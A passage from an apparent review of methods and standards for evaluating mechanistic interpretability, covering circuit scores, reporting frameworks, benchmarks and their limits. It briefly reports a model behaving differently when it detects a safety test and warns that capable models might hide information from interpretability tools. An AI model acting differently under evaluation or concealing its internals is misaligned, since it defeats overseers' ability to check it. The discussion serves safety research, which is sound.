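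The gap between scores on different diagnostics can be just as large for a single circuit. An IOI circuit in Gemma-2-2B scored a perfect 1.00 on patching but 0.24 on ablation, and did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. Readers of a paper that reported only the patching score would not see these weaknesses.

Shared code still leaves many choices to its users. A second EAP-IG run on the same task and model, used in the toolkit's description to illustrate the default settings, has an ablation score of 0.33 instead of 0.70. Users can also choose which diagnostics to run, so the toolkit makes selective reporting easy to avoid but can't prevent it.

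Barez and colleagues propose a reporting standard for all of mechanistic interpretability, with five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which they have a clear effect |
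| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and wordings? | Overlap between features from different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablating them, ablating everything else, and testing other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Do people understand the model better with the explanation? | Accuracy at predicting the model, with and without it |

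A researcher who follows the standard first defines the behaviour and what would count as success. They then test baselines, such as random directions or single neurons, and repeat the runs with different seeds and settings. Finally, they report results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable results, along with failures and unexplained behaviour.

This would directly address hand-picked examples and missing baselines, but it would not make scores comparable, because it leaves important parts of the protocol open. For example, the formulas for necessity and sufficiency replace activations with "some reference values" without specifying which ones, and the IOI circuit shows how much that choice can matter.

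The formula for specificity similarly leaves open which behaviours to test. It divides a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If the effect is 6 on the target and 2 on each of two others, specificity is 6/10, or 0.6. If a second researcher tests three more behaviours and finds an effect of 2 on each, specificity falls to 6/16, or about 0.38, for the same component. The two numbers would be comparable only if a benchmark fixed the list of behaviours.

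Barez and colleagues present their framework as a starting point. They acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis. They also warn that measuring all five dimensions could be too expensive for large studies, particularly because of the human experiments.

### Falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction

Lee and colleagues set three criteria that interpretability claims would have to meet before anyone could use them to evaluate AI models. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted experiment could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and the finding holds for other inputs. It is predictive if researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in conditions nobody has tested.

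Their main example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on these sentences could stand for "doctor" or for "male". In the first case, the model may be inferring gender from profession, which would be a bias. In the second, it is only passing on the person's gender. Both readings fit the data, and only a sentence that breaks the pattern, such as one about a female doctor, can distinguish them.

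They then graded four families of methods. Concept bottleneck models, one of the four, predict concepts chosen by experts and base their answer on those predictions. "Attention" methods explain a model's answer by the parts of the input that its attention heads weight most heavily.

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
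| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three criteria. The grades are hard to check because the paper gives no scoring procedure, and a single grade for a whole family hides large differences within it. The criteria are more useful when researchers apply them to a particular claim. Researchers who claim that a feature causes refusals, for example, would have to state which intervention should stop the refusals, on which inputs, and what result would count against the claim.

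Probing's good grade for reproducibility also shows why one criterion is not enough. The probes for film reviews would probably give similar accuracy on every run, but they gave similar accuracy on random networks too, so a highly reproducible result may reveal nothing about what the network learned.

### Practical tasks as the standard

Some researchers would judge a method mainly by what it achieves. Barez and colleagues summarise a 2025 statement of this view, which Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind call pragmatic interpretability. Its proponents argue that researchers don't need a full account of a model to make AI safer. Researchers should instead choose tasks that they can measure on current models and that stand in for problems expected in more powerful ones, then use whatever works, including methods that don't involve examining the model's internals.

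Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. Anthropic's researchers found a steering direction that suppressed this awareness and used it to examine how the model behaved without that awareness. This made their evaluation more informative, even though they did not fully explain how the model recognises a test.

This standard requires comparing interpretability tools with the best available alternative, and the tools have often lost. Prompting beat SAEs in AxBench, and AuditBench's most successful tools used only text. A researcher who cares about the outcome would switch to those methods. The standard's weak point is the choice of task, since planted behaviours like AuditBench's may not resemble the natural ones researchers care about.

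Practical tasks also need null models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a measure of usefulness can produce false discoveries like any other score. If a steering direction improves a model's honesty, it should do so more than a random direction of the same length. Without that comparison, researchers can't rule out that disturbing the model in any direction would have produced the improvement.

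### Objections to common benchmarks

A benchmark needs a definition of success, and interpretability researchers may not know enough yet to give one. Many of them moved from neurons to SAE features, and some now argue for moving back. A benchmark created at any point along the way would have rewarded improvements to whatever unit was popular at the time. SAEBench ranks SAEs against each other, so scores on it could rise for years even if SAEs are the wrong tool. Researchers with a different idea of what to look for would have nothing to submit.

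This objection is serious against benchmarks that accept only one kind of explanation, but weaker against those that compare rival kinds. MIB scored SAE features and plain neurons on the same tasks, and the results gave researchers a reason to doubt SAEs. Benchmarks can also change, as the audit of SAEBench's metrics recommends. Leo Gao, who defends the aim of understanding models completely, proposes starting with lenient metrics and adopting stricter ones as methods improve.

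People will also tune their methods to any score that affects publication or funding. The evidence for this objection is strong. Blurring saliency maps raises their ROAR scores, and Arora and colleagues' method led MIB's circuit leaderboard using a training target very close to the leaderboard's metric. MIB's private test set stops researchers from fitting their methods to particular prompts, but they can still fit them to the scoring formula because the hidden prompts are scored with the same one.

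Reporting several metrics helps if they have different weaknesses, but ROAR and ROAD shared one, since blurring improved scores on both. A better safeguard is to include a test that the method's designers did not optimise for, and to check whether an obviously uninformative method can score well on it. Abandoning shared benchmarks would not remove the incentive to optimise for scores, because researchers can also tune evaluations they design themselves, and outsiders would find this harder to notice than tuning to a public formula like MIB's.

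A third worry is scale. Much of the most careful work uses GPT-2 small, networks with a few heads, or artificial data, while current frontier models are far larger and carry out long chains of reasoning. Some methods may never scale to them. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that span several layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. They also warn that capable models might learn to store information in ways known tools can't read, which no test on GPT-2 could reveal.

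Small tests are still useful for ruling methods out, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued for their artificial data. Passing a small test is much weaker evidence than failing one, so companies should not use a leaderboard of small tasks to choose a tool for checking a frontier model. AuditBench, which uses 70-billion-parameter models, shows that larger tests are possible when the method has to find a behaviour, but nobody has an equivalent for mechanisms in a model that size.

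Different aims also require different tests. Someone repairing a model needs to know which components to change, while someone explaining a loan refusal needs an account that the applicant can follow. No single ranking can serve both, and even "faithfulness" covered two aims that MIB had to separate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that researchers may choose their aims freely, but argues that once they have fixed the question, the form of the explanation and the measure of error, how well an explanation performs is a matter of fact. This answers the charge that pluralism makes evaluation subjective. However, two papers with different questions still cannot be compared, however carefully each states its own.

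Researchers can still compare methods whose aims overlap, such as SAEs, circuits and steering directions used for the same steering task. Barez and colleagues leave open how to fairly compare methods whose aims don't overlap.

Strict standards could also discourage exploration. In 2015 and 2016, researchers examined individual neurons in recurrent networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. These observations helped start the field, but few would have met a requirement for several seeds, causal tests and human experiments. New ideas usually begin with a few striking examples, and a reviewer following a checklist can easily reject ideas at that stage.

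*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The exemption is sensible but needs a boundary, because readers can still take a firm conclusion from a paper presented as exploratory. The boundary could reasonably depend on what the paper claims. A paper that shows an interesting neuron is exploratory, but if it states that 90% of neurons have one main job, it is reporting a measurement, and readers need to know how the researchers counted. A null test that needs little compute would also help exploratory work by showing early on which patterns appear in random networks.

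### Where the proposals conflict

If several explanations can be correct, a method may fail a reproducibility test even though each run found a correct one. In the network with two copies of the input, one run of an algorithm might return A and another B. Lee and colleagues' criterion would seem to count this as a failure, because the runs found different mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* implies instead that each run found one member of a set of explanations, and that the mistake would be to present either as the only answer. Researchers can reconcile these views by requiring the whole set to be stable across runs, but finding the whole set is much harder than finding one circuit.

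CircuitKIT's comparison with known heads raises the same issue. If GPT-2 has only one circuit for IOI, CD-T's failure to find any of the known heads counts against it. If several sets of components are sufficient, CD-T may have found another. Neither the high patching and ablation scores nor the lack of overlap shows which is true. Researchers would need interventions for which the two circuits predict different outputs.

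Barez and colleagues want strong methods to do well on all five dimensions, whereas a pragmatic researcher would accept a method that does well on one task. A probe that reliably detects deception but that nobody can explain would score poorly on human interpretability, yet it could still be the best monitor available. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a third position, leaving studies of what people understand outside its framework.

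The deepest conflict is over how much understanding safety requires. Gao and others who want complete explanations argue that partial ones can't rule out a hidden failure, while pragmatic researchers doubt that complete explanations are necessary. The answer may depend on what a developer wants to show. A practical test is enough to show that a known behaviour has become rarer, but a claim that a model has no hidden objective covers the whole network, including the parts nobody examined. For claims of the second kind, Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much the search covered, for example that no deception circuit was found among the top 10% of components by attribution score.
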